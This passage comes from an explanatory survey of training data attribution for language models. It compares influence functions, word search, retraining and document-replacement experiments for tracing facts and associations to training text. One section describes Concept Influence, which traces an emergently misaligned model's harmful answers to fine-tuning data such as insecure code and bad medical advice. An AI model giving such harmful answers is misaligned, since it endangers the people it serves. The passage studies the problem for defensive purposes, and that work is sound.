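This has the same form as the measure of association strength used earlier. Without normalisation, it estimates the passage's influence on that strength directly. The scores below are invented:

| Passage | Brazil | Average of other countries | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement for a coffee machine | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
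| Report on Brazil's coffee harvest | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Guide to the beaches of Rio | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

Changing the product instead of the country shows why the model prefers coffee to football after "Brazil". In the 100-passage example, removing a coffee passage lowers log P(coffee) − log P(football) by about 1/60, and removing a football passage raises it by about 1/30. Removing a sugar passage has no effect on the difference, because it raises both probabilities by the same proportion.

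Sindlinger and colleagues compared rankings with and without a contrast, using pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany". The two rankings were fairly similar for facts and for two of the four grammatical patterns they studied. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", and for words such as "anymore", the correct sentence alone was not enough. They did not test associations between countries and products, but adding a contrast requires only a few more query gradients.

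### Gender associations in word embeddings

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) were the first to apply influence functions directly to associations, before today's large language models. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, they traced links between gender and academic subjects to individual documents. Word embeddings give each word one fixed vector, and words from similar contexts have similar vectors. They used GloVe, which learns the vectors from a table of how often words occur near each other.

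They measured the association with the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. For each science or arts word *c*, the test compares its similarity to male and female words, where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

g(c) = mean similarity to male words − mean similarity to female words

effect size = (mean g of science words − mean g of arts words) / standard deviation of g over all of them

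A positive effect size means that science words are closer to male words than arts words are. The effect size was 1.14 for a corpus of New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007.

A document's contribution is the effect size with the document minus the effect size without it. To estimate this for every document, Brunet and colleagues subtracted the document's co-occurrences from the table and used an influence function to predict how the vectors would change. To simplify the calculation, they held all of GloVe's other parameters constant. The curvature matrix then splits into a small block for each word, 200 by 200 for the newspaper corpus, and only the words in the test need new vectors.

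#### Checking the scores by removal and retraining

Brunet and colleagues could not check the predicted effects of single documents, because removing one document changed the results less than the random variation between training runs. They removed sets of documents, some with extreme predicted effects and some chosen at random, and trained new embeddings several times for each set. The predicted and actual effect sizes agreed closely (r² of at least 0.985). Removing the documents changed the effect size significantly for 38 of the 40 targeted sets and 2 of the 36 random ones. The targeted sets came from the two ends of the ranking, and such a wide range of effects makes a high correlation easier to reach. The result is therefore limited evidence that the scores of typical documents are accurate.

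The influence scores were also much better than co-occurrence counts for finding the documents that contributed most to the association. Brunet and colleagues removed the top ten documents from a corpus of Simple English Wikipedia, as ranked by a measure based on positive PMI, and the effect size fell by 4%. Removing the ten with the highest influence scores reduced it by 40%.

Most of the influential newspaper articles made intuitive sense. A list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men, strengthened the association, and an article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy weakened it. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms alongside the gendered words, so a search for co-occurrences of the test words would have missed them.

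Removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the association. So few were needed partly because of a weakness in the test, which gives every word in a group the same weight even though a few documents can change a rare word's vector a lot. Many of the influential documents contained the test's rarest words, such as "astronomy" and "hers". When Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the association in GloVe, less than 1% of the corpus, the effect size also fell in word2vec, a different embedding program, from 1.35 to 0.11.

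These results don't show that influence functions work equally well for language models. GloVe learns directly from co-occurrence counts, and its curvature matrix splits into a separate block for each word, whereas a language model's parameters all interact.

### Replacing the query with a concept

Scores for a sentence depend on everything in it. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that had learned to give harmful answers and was asked how to take revenge. Its answer recommended buying a weapon but also mentioned identity verification, privacy and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions gave the most weight to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

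Their method, Concept Influence, replaces the loss on the query with the strength of a concept inside the model. Each layer of a model represents the text as a vector of activations, *a*. Researchers can often find a direction *v* in this space that corresponds to a concept, for instance by comparing the activations for texts that express it with those for texts that do not. The product v · a measures how strongly the concept is active, and the score becomes

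score(z) = −∇(v · a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The minus sign makes the score positive for passages that strengthen the concept. With a direction for "evil", the highest-ranked groups for the revenge answer were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues also derived two faster versions by dropping terms from the formula. Projection difference compares how active the concept is in a training response and in the model's own response to the same prompt. Vector filter measures how active the concept is when the model processes the training example. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with vector filter, 142 with projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time to estimate the curvature.

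To test the rankings, they fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half the examples contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or wrong arithmetic. They then removed the highest-ranked examples and fine-tuned again. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Concept Influence reduced "evil" answers more than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. Vector filter sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data, where nothing in the text looks evil. But it outperformed all the other methods on a dataset of real conversations with few harmful examples.

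Vector filter finds data that contain the concept. It doesn't measure how training on an example would change the model, so it is closer to a search by meaning than to an estimate of influence. Its good results show that this is sometimes enough to find data that cause the behaviour, at least in small fine-tuning datasets.

Kowal and colleagues studied broad traits rather than links between two concepts. Scoring passages by a coffee direction alone would find passages about coffee in general. To study coffee's association with Brazil, an investigator would need to compare, for example, how active the coffee direction is after "Brazil is famous for its" and after the same phrase with other countries' names.

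### Which loss and which tokens to use

Two less obvious choices can affect the ranking more than the curvature does. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew exactly which documents stated each fact and could vary how many there were.

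Repeating a fact in more documents made those documents harder to find. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share that EK-FAC ranked near the top fell from 0.70 to 0.45. For TRAK, another gradient-based method, it fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. This matters for associations such as the one between Japan and kimonos, which appear many thousands of times in a large corpus.

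The loss is part of the explanation. When a model predicts a token with probability *p*, the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of 1 − p. If the model already gives "coffee" a probability of 99% in a passage, this factor is 0.01, so that word adds almost nothing to the score even though it states the association. Yu and colleagues replaced the usual loss with the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)), whose gradient points in the same direction but lacks this factor.

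The other choice is how to combine the tokens in a document. The standard score averages over all of them, so a few relevant words may have little effect on it when there are hundreds of irrelevant ones. Yu and colleagues averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents per fact, gradient similarity found 1% of the right documents with the standard choices, 30% with the top ten tokens alone, 35% with log-odds alone and 100% with both changes.

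Grosse and colleagues point out that each token's score reflects the prediction of the next token, so in "President George Washington" the influence from learning to predict "George" appears on "President". Each position also carries information from the rest of the passage, so removing the highest-scoring token would not necessarily have the largest effect.

The log-odds change also has a drawback, because it removes the factor of 1 − p, which is correct for measuring what one passage contributes. If 99 of 100 passages continued with coffee, removing one would hardly change the model, so its score should be close to zero. In the original Brazil example, using log-odds for the passages changes the scores from 0.67, −1 and −1 to 1.67, −1.43 and −1.11, so football and sugar wrongly differ again. Log-odds scores are therefore better for finding all the passages that together taught an association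 than for estimating what each author's work contributed.

A retraining test with existing data supports using log-odds for such a search. Yu and colleagues removed the documents ranked highest for a set of facts and trained the model again. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 40% with the log-odds version of TRAK, compared with 8% with the standard version. Restricting the score to the top ten tokens made little difference in that test. Chang and colleagues, however, got their best results for pretraining data with the usual loss. They attribute TRAK's poor results in their tests largely to its lack of normalisation and to a correction it applies to whole passages instead of single tokens. The two studies therefore do not directly contradict each other.

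It is unclear how far the gains from choosing tokens extend to pretraining, because Yu and colleagues tested single-token answers in models fine-tuned on one task at a time. The best number of tokens to keep also varied between tasks, and an investigator searching a real corpus usually has no list of correct passages for choosing that number.

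## How often influence scores find the right passages

An investigator who ranks the passages in a corpus by their influence on "Brazil is famous for its coffee" can check the top ones by reading them to see whether they link Brazil with coffee, or by testing whether training on them changes the model. A passage can pass one check and fail the other. For example, a sentence about Brazil's coffee exports states the association, but it has almost no effect by itself if the corpus contains many thousands like it.

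### Measures of success

Tests of the first kind usually involve facts, because it is fairly clear which passages state them. Precision at ten is the share of the ten highest-ranked passages that state the fact. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, across questions, of one divided by the rank of the first such passage. If that passage ranks first for one question and fourth for another, the MRR is (1 + 1/4) / 2, or 0.625.

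For the second check, Chang and colleagues use the tail-patch test, a substitute for retraining that takes little compute. They train the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and record how much the probability of the answer changes. They repeat this for each of the top ten passages, starting from the same finished model each time, and average the changes over all questions.

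The tail-patch test measures what a passage would add to the finished model, which may differ from what it contributed during training. A sentence that taught the model a fact early on may add little once the model knows it. The test also gives gradient methods an advantage, because a small training step on a passage changes the log-probability of the answer by roughly the step size times the dot product of the passage's gradient and the answer's gradient, which is close to what those methods compute.

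When models are small enough to retrain many times, researchers often report the linear datamodeling score. They train models on many random subsets of the data, such as halves, and use the influence scores to predict how each model will behave. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual results. Suppose a method ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by their predicted probability of "coffee", and the actual ranking is 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the score is 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24), or 0.8. Because only the order counts, a method could score 1 even if all its predicted effects were ten times too small.

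### Word search and gradients on factual questions

Early results favoured ordinary word search. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual Google model, on Wikipedia sentences with a name blanked out. They traced only the facts the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards, so the fine-tuning sentences were the likely source.

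One study compared BM25 with the gradient method TracIn and with a method that compares the model's internal activations. It also tested the methods on invented facts about entities whose names varied, so "entity-4" could appear elsewhere as "IV-entity".

| Method | MRR, real facts | MRR, invented facts | Precision at ten, invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.877 | 52% |
| TracIn | 0.624 | 1.000 | 99.5% |
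| Activations | 0.643 | 0.996 | 97% |

BM25, which doesn't use the model, won on real facts but lost on invented ones. The model could not have already known the invented facts, and their wording varied more than that of the real ones, which makes word search harder. The experiment doesn't show which of these two differences mattered more.

Akyürek and colleagues emphasise that passages get low influence scores if the model can already predict what they state, a problem they call saturation. It probably affects any association that a model learned early in pretraining from thousands of passages.

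On real facts, TracIn scored higher with checkpoints from mT5's original pretraining (0.624) than with checkpoints from the fine-tuning in which the model learned the facts (0.486). The higher score may therefore reflect similar content more than the effect of training on a sentence.

Each kind of method has typical errors. *FASTTRACK* (2024) found that BM25 did much worse after paraphrasing and sometimes returned a passage that contradicted the query. TracIn tended to return sentences with the same blanked-out word, regardless of what they stated about it.

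These early tests were also easier than searching a whole corpus, because Akyürek and colleagues ranked only the sentences that stated the fact and about 300 others for each question. Chang and colleagues found that TRAK, another gradient method, had an MRR of 0.401 in a test of this size but 0.001 when they searched all 19.6 million sentences in their Wikipedia collection.

#### TrackStar's results

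Chang and colleagues ran both kinds of check on 5,415 facts with their 8-billion-parameter model. They searched the Wikipedia sentences first, then all of C4, the model's training corpus. Besides BM25 and their own method, TrackStar, they tested Gecko, which represents the meaning of each text as a vector. The tail-patch figures are in percentage points:

| Method | MRR, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | MRR, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
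|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 | 0.687 | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31 | 0.636 | +0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 | 0.338 | +2.11 |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more. Their effect was also larger than that of Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact, which scored +0.52.

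Being based on gradients doesn't guarantee a good tail-patch result. Ranking the C4 passages by gradient products without normalisation gave only +0.04.

Many of the passages TrackStar retrieved supported the answer only indirectly. For the question of where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, an Ethiopian-American professor. The shared first name may have helped the model guess Addis Ababa. For a question about a man's native language, a passage saying he was born in Amsterdam supported the answer "Dutch". Other results were noise, such as a podcast about video games and comics for the question of where Cadillac was founded.

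At least one of TrackStar's top ten C4 passages stated the fact for 51.5% of the facts. That figure is approximate because Chang and colleagues used another model to judge the passages, and in a manual check, 13% of its positive judgements and 11% of its negative ones were wrong. TrackStar found more passages that stated the facts with larger models and longer training, which suggests that better models rely more on such passages.

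TrackStar's advantage on the tail-patch test doesn't hold in every experiment. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and had it write 25 sentences. For each sentence, they took one training step on the top ten passages together and measured the relative change in the sentence's probability. The average change was 57.0% for BM25, 8.9% for TrackStar and 8.8% for random passages.

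This version of the test counts any change, including one that makes the sentence less likely. Berdoz and colleagues also left out the part of TrackStar that adapts it to a set of similar questions. Their result still shows that the ranking of the methods depends on the model, the queries and the details of the test.

### Filtering out a property and trying to recover it

Sindlinger and colleagues published a stricter test in November 2026. Earlier studies of pretraining had judged passages by their content or by one extra training step, without checking that the model needed them. Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to establish this first:

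1. They split a corpus into text with a certain property, such as sentences containing reflexive pronouns, and the remaining text.
2. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another on only the remaining text, starting from the same initial parameters.
3. They kept the test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.
4. They ranked training sentences by their influence on these test sentences and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

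The properties were four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts. For grammar, the models had to prefer a correct sentence to an incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. The facts came from the BEAR test, where each question has about 32 possible answers on average. The models had to answer three differently worded versions of a question correctly. The rankings used the contrast between the correct and incorrect sentences.

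The table gives the results for the largest grammar models, which trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and for the two models used for facts. Precision is for the best of the three influence methods:

| Property | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Best precision at ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
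| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

These precision figures are far above chance, since each ranking covered about five million sentences and only a tiny fraction stated any given fact. But in most cases, more than half of the top ten sentences lacked the property. K-FAC worked best for grammar and TrackStar for facts, while plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

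Influence scores can miss text that retraining shows to be important, as they did with reflexive pronouns. Retraining without the sentences that contain these pronouns lowered accuracy to chance, yet at most 30% of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores contained the pattern. Many of the others were related, such as "the boy hurt his knee", which links a boy with "his". BM25 found sentences with the pattern every time, because the pronouns alone are enough to identify it.

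For facts, BM25 did worse than the best influence method, but the contrast put it at a disadvantage. BM25's scores for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only because of the countries' names, so the contrast ranks passages about France highly whether or not they mention Paris. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked passages by the correct sentence alone. The experiment therefore doesn't overturn the earlier finding that word search is better at finding statements of fact.

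#### Facts that survived the filtering

Sindlinger and colleagues tested 601 facts in Common Corpus and 3,221 in Wikipedia, using only facts whose two names occurred together at least ten times. For each fact that the full model knew, they removed every sentence that mentioned both names. If one of the names had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that mentioned it alone. They kept the sentences that mentioned only a more common name, such as France, because deleting them all would change the whole corpus.

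Removing the sentences that most directly stated the facts lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points for Common Corpus and 3.2 for Wikipedia. The full models knew about 113 and 660 of the supported facts, and the filtered models lost 52 and 261 of these, so they still knew more than half. The filter probably missed some unusual names, and a model can guess a fact or infer it from related ones, as Christoph and colleagues suggested for facts without a matching sentence.

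Even the 52 and 261 lost facts may not all depend on the removed text. A fall of 3.7 points is a net loss of about 22 facts out of 601, so the filtered model must have correctly answered about 30 that the full model got wrong. The same calculation gives about 158 such gains on Wikipedia. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute some of these gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, the model may be more likely to choose Prague as the Czech capital when the sentences about Warsaw are gone.

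Chance probably explains some of the changes too. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each of the two models only once, with the training text in a different order for each. If chance causes about as many losses as gains, many of the 52 and 261 losses might have happened without any filtering, and no method could then find text responsible for those losses. Training several pairs of models with different random seeds would show which facts the filtered models lose every time.

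### Passages that name only one of the two concepts

For the Wikipedia model, 19% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten named both entities in the fact, and 66% named only one. For "Paris is the capital of France", the sentences naming only one would include those that mention Paris but not France. Sindlinger and colleagues ask whether such sentences are errors or part of the reason the model gives the right answer.

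Some of the passages counted as misses probably contributed to the association. The filter had removed many sentences with only one of the names, but Sindlinger and colleagues counted these as misses when they calculated precision. The figures of 35% and 26% therefore understate how often the scores recovered removed text. Sentences with one name are also far more common than those with both, and a model trained on many sentences about France becomes more likely to answer "France" to any question about a country.

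Sindlinger and colleagues cite similar evidence from grammar. In a study by Dai and colleagues, removing the most influential sentences that lacked the grammatical pattern being studied reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. Influence scores can therefore identify sentences that help a model learn a pattern without containing it.

Other high-ranking sentences look more like errors of the method, especially the short fragments that normalisation favours.

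Whether a sentence that names only one of the concepts counts as a cause also depends on the question. Like the coffee-machine advertisement earlier, such a sentence may raise the probability of an answer without strengthening the association. Sindlinger and colleagues compared different answers for the same subject, such as France and Germany for Paris. This comparison doesn't cancel a general preference for "France". Subtracting the score for "France" after other cities would cancel much of that preference, and might move passages that name both concepts up the list.

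A direct test would compare a model retrained after removing only the high-scoring sentences with one name to a model retrained after removing similar sentences with low scores. Sindlinger and colleagues did not run this test for facts.

#### What might change in a larger model

The largest model in the study was GPT-2 medium, which is tiny by current standards, so the precision figures may not apply to larger models. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages state the facts more often as models improve, which suggests that precision could be higher. But Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

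Precision could be lower in a search of the full corpora. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked all the removed sentences for each fact but only a sample of five million others. The full corpora contain many more sentences that mention Paris or France alone, and some of these could displace removed sentences from the top ten.

### Doubts about what the scores estimate

Even a perfect list of relevant passages wouldn't show that influence scores predict the effects of retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared the two directly. They removed single training examples from small neural networks, 20 examples per network, and trained each network again. They found five reasons why the results differed from the scores:

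- Retraining starts from the initial parameters, while an influence function starts from the finished model. A network can end up with quite different parameters in the two cases.
- The damping term keeps the estimated parameters close to their present values, but nothing does so in retraining.
- Training usually stops early, so some of the change after retraining simply comes from further training.
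- The formula treats the effect of removing an example as a straight line, which is accurate only for small changes.
- Software can only approximate the calculation with the inverse curvature.

Three differences accounted for most of the mismatch: starting point, damping and incomplete training. In a two-layer language model, incomplete training mattered most.

Bae and colleagues argue that the scores are accurate answers to a different question. They call the quantity that the scores estimate the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. To calculate it directly, one starts from the finished model and minimises

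change in outputs on the training data − ε × loss on the example + (λ/2) × squared distance from the present parameters

The minus sign makes the model fit the example worse, and the other two terms hold everything else nearly constant, as in the interpretation that Grosse and colleagues later adopted. For networks that classify handwritten digits, the scores had these correlations with the measured changes in loss:

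| Network | Retraining from the start | Further training of the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 examples per network, a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 could easily arise by chance, so most of the retraining figures are indistinguishable from zero. The influence scores clearly agree with the PBRF, and Bae and colleagues say that this agreement is enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples.

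Researchers still use the PBRF as a standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a response. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) estimates the influence of groups of examples and evaluates its estimates against the PBRF rather than against retraining.

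The PBRF is less useful for tracing an association, because the causal claim is about how a model would behave if it had been trained without certain passages. A method could match the PBRF perfectly and still mispredict the result of retraining. Bae and colleagues also found that the straight-line approximation became much worse as they removed more examples, and testing a common association may require removing thousands of passages.

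#### Random variation between training runs

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that scores from influence functions can be right even if they correlate poorly with the effects of retraining without single examples. Removing one example from a large dataset usually changes a model less than the random variation between training runs does, as Brunet and colleagues found with word embeddings, and this noise lowers the correlation.

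Detecting such an effect can take a very large number of training runs. Suppose removing a passage lowers log P(coffee) by 0.001, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.1. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 157,000 runs with the passage and as many without it. If removing a group of passages lowered log P(coffee) by 0.1, detecting the difference would take about 16 runs of each kind.

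Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend comparing the whole distribution of results with and without a training example. In one small experiment, removing one example hardly changed the average prediction but greatly increased the variation between runs. The linear datamodeling score compares averages, so it would miss such an effect.

They also prove that the usual formula can be correct even if the loss doesn't have a single lowest point. They start from unrolled differentiation, which follows every training step to calculate how a slight change in one example's weight would affect the final parameters. Under certain conditions, the result approaches the influence-function formula as training goes on, except in directions where the loss is flat. On a small task of predicting the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

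This answers part of Bae and colleagues' criticism. But the proof applies only when the step size shrinks in a particular way and training settles at a local minimum, so it doesn't guarantee accurate scores for a language model whose training stopped earlier.

#### Errors in methods that follow the training steps

Methods that follow the training steps should avoid the problem of incomplete training, but they introduce other errors. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested these methods by leaving one example out of a single training step and repeating the remaining steps exactly as before. Keeping the examples in the same order makes the results much less noisy than those of ordinary retraining.

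The main avoidable error was that existing methods assume plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. Its scores had a higher Spearman correlation with the true effects in every setting they tested:

| Model and training | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
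|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from treating the effect on each update as linear. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in training. That suggests it would be larger in pretraining, which takes a very large number of steps, usually at higher learning rates than fine-tuning. A passage about kimonos from early in pretraining would be among the hardest to score accurately.

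Deng and colleagues also tested something narrower than full retraining. They removed an example from one step of a particular run, so a correct score measures how much the example mattered in that run. If the examples had been in another order, the same example might have mattered more or less.

### How far different methods agree

An investigator might trust a list of passages more if several methods ranked the same passages highly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 methods, using seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. The methods belonged to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activations, text embeddings from other models, and shared words.

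Methods in the same family agreed moderately on how to rank training examples. Agreement between families was low and varied by task, but was similar across models. Switching from BM25 to a gradient method should therefore produce a substantially different ranking, and switching between gradient methods may also change it.

Earlier studies found that methods from different families were about equally useful for some tasks. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that this is because the methods often agree on which of two examples matters more, even if their full rankings differ. Methods that often agree in this way can still have a low correlation. If two methods put 65% of all pairs in the same order and 35% in the opposite order, their Kendall correlation is the difference between those shares, or only 0.30.

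For tracing an association, agreement near the top of the list matters more than agreement further down. Schoenegger and Roth drew their pairs at random, and in a large dataset, neither example in most such pairs has much to do with the query. Two methods could agree on many of these pairs and still put different passages in the top ten.

When methods agree, they may be responding to the same superficial feature. Schoenegger and Roth examined individual cases more closely and found that agreement between families of methods partly reflected shared words and the format of the prompts. A passage that contains "Brazil is famous for its coffee" word for word will probably rank highly under both BM25 and a gradient method, so the second result adds little evidence that the model learned the association from that passage.

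## Changing the data and retraining

Word searches and influence scores find passages that might explain an association. To test whether those passages caused it, an investigator can change them, retrain the model and measure the association again. This is the strongest test of cause because the investigator controls what differs between the two models. For example, comparing two models whose training text differs only in passages about kimonos largely separates the effect of those passages from the effect of everything else people write about Japan, which a comparison between Japan and Kenya can't do.

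*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition of a causal effect, which is the measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change to some property of the data. By this definition, passages can be a cause without being the only cause. If removing a set of passages and retraining makes the model's link between Japan and kimonos half as strong, those passages caused part of the link.

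### What to change and where to restart

Suppose a corpus contains the sentence "Japanese brides may wear a white kimono". An investigator can do one of three things with the passage around it:

- **Delete it.** This also removes whatever else the passage teaches, and it shortens the corpus, as in Kandpal and colleagues' retraining check.
- **Replace it** with an unrelated passage of the same length. The amount of training stays the same, but the corpus still loses some text about Japan and some about weddings.
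- **Edit it**, for example by changing "Japanese" to "Kenyan". The rest of the passage stays, but the new sentence may teach the model to link Kenya with kimonos.

Nadkarni and colleagues point out that small edits allow more precise tests but may have no effect. Removing many documents is more likely to change the model, but it also changes how often words and subjects appear in the corpus.

Training from scratch tests the passages' effect over the whole of training, but it takes a lot of computing power. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, checking the results by retraining took about 5,700 hours of graphics processor time, or a month on a machine with eight processors.

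Restarting from a checkpoint takes much less computation than retraining from the beginning. The investigator needs the model's parameters at that point, the optimizer's running averages, and the remaining text in its original order. However, this tests only the effect of passages that come after the checkpoint. A model that has already learned to link Japan with kimonos may keep the link even if none of the later text mentions it.

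### Replacing documents early in OLMo 2's training

Nadkarni and colleagues restarted training OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from early checkpoints. They tested the models on facts such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens" by having them choose the answer from a list. For each stretch of training, they picked facts that the model first answered correctly at the end of that stretch and still answered correctly at every later checkpoint they examined. Checking the later checkpoints made it less likely that they picked facts the model had only guessed.

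They then replaced every document in that stretch mentioning both names in a fact with an unrelated document from the next stretch. More than 96% of the replacements had the same number of tokens as the originals. In a more drastic version, they replaced every document that mentioned either name.

| Model | Training steps | Facts | Documents replaced (both names) | Documents replaced (either name) |
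|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1,500–2,000 | 121 | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| 1B | 2,500–3,000 | 367 | 4.7% | 35.0% |
| 7B | 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% | 43.7% |
| 7B | 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% | 17.3% |

Nadkarni and colleagues trained each version five times and compared the results with five reruns on the original text. Accuracy fell in every case without the documents that mentioned both names, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of question. If the model had learned the facts entirely from these documents, accuracy would have fallen to the baseline. They suggest that the model may also have learned from co-occurrences in earlier text, or from chains of documents that connect the two names indirectly.

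When they replaced every document that mentioned either name, the models didn't learn the facts. This shows that the replaced documents were necessary as a group, but they made up between 28% and 53% of the tokens in each stretch. Losing so much text might have harmed the models in general. Accuracy on the other facts in the test set hardly changed, which is evidence against this, although the models had probably not yet learned many of those facts and so could not lose them. Replacing an equally large random share of the documents would have been a better control.

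In another version, Nadkarni and colleagues tested whether the particular pair of names matters. They replaced the documents that mentioned both names with documents that expressed the same relation for other pairs, such as other countries and their capitals. This had about the same effect as using unrelated documents, so the model needed text about the specific pair, not just more examples of the relation.

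Adding co-occurrences made the models learn facts sooner. Nadkarni and colleagues took facts that a model did not learn until the next checkpoint and moved the documents that mentioned both names into the earlier stretch of training. Accuracy on these facts rose well above the baseline but stayed below 100%, even though the original model knew all of them by the next checkpoint.

#### Search results and pronouns

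Exam questions often have no obvious pair of names to search for, so Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the 1,000 documents that best matched each question and its answer. They found these documents using either BM25 or a method that searches by meaning. On SciQ, a test of science questions, replacing the documents found by BM25 lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 89.8% to 48.3%, while replacing those found by meaning lowered it to 59.4%. Always giving the most common answer would score 25%.

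BM25's documents had the larger effect for both models on all three tests, which shows that a simple word search can find a set of documents that affects what a model learns. But those documents also contained more tokens each time (18.9% of the text compared with 10.3% in the SciQ example), so the experiment doesn't show that BM25 is better at finding the documents that matter.

The gender experiment tests associations closer to those in a bias audit. The test sentences mention two occupations and a pronoun, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and the model has to identify whom the pronoun refers to. Nadkarni and colleagues chose sentences that the model got right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't. They then changed the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender in documents that mentioned those occupations. This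 altered only 0.4% to 0.7% of the tokens and reduced the accuracy gap in both models for both male and female stereotypes.

The edit changed "he" to "she" near "developer", which both removed evidence for the stereotype and added evidence against it. The result therefore shows that pronouns in these documents influence the bias, but not how much deleting the documents would have reduced it. The samples for the larger model were also small, with 29 and 18 sentence pairs.

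All these experiments were short and early in training. The smaller model trained for 500 steps at a time and the larger one for 150, and no experiment went past step 6,000. A model that missed a fact in one stretch could have learned it in the next, so the results show what affects *when* a model learns a fact, but not whether a finished model would lack it.

### Removing facts from a Persian corpus

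In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) altered the data for a whole training stage. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. To test whether the model could use facts from English when answering in Persian, they removed 500 facts from the Persian text in several ways and trained one model on each version.

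The models had to choose the right answer from five options in Persian. The wrong options were deliberately close to the right one, such as other large cities in the same country.

| Persian training text | Share removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | None | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without sentences that name the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
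| Subject's sentences replaced with neutral ones | 8.09% | 28.0% |
| Without random other sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% |
| No Persian training | – | 26.0% |

The random-removal control makes this study more convincing than one that only deletes the relevant text. It removed nearly as much text as the version without the subject, but kept every sentence that named a subject or object from the 500 facts. Accuracy didn't fall with this control, so the loss of text by itself can't explain the drop to 32.4%.

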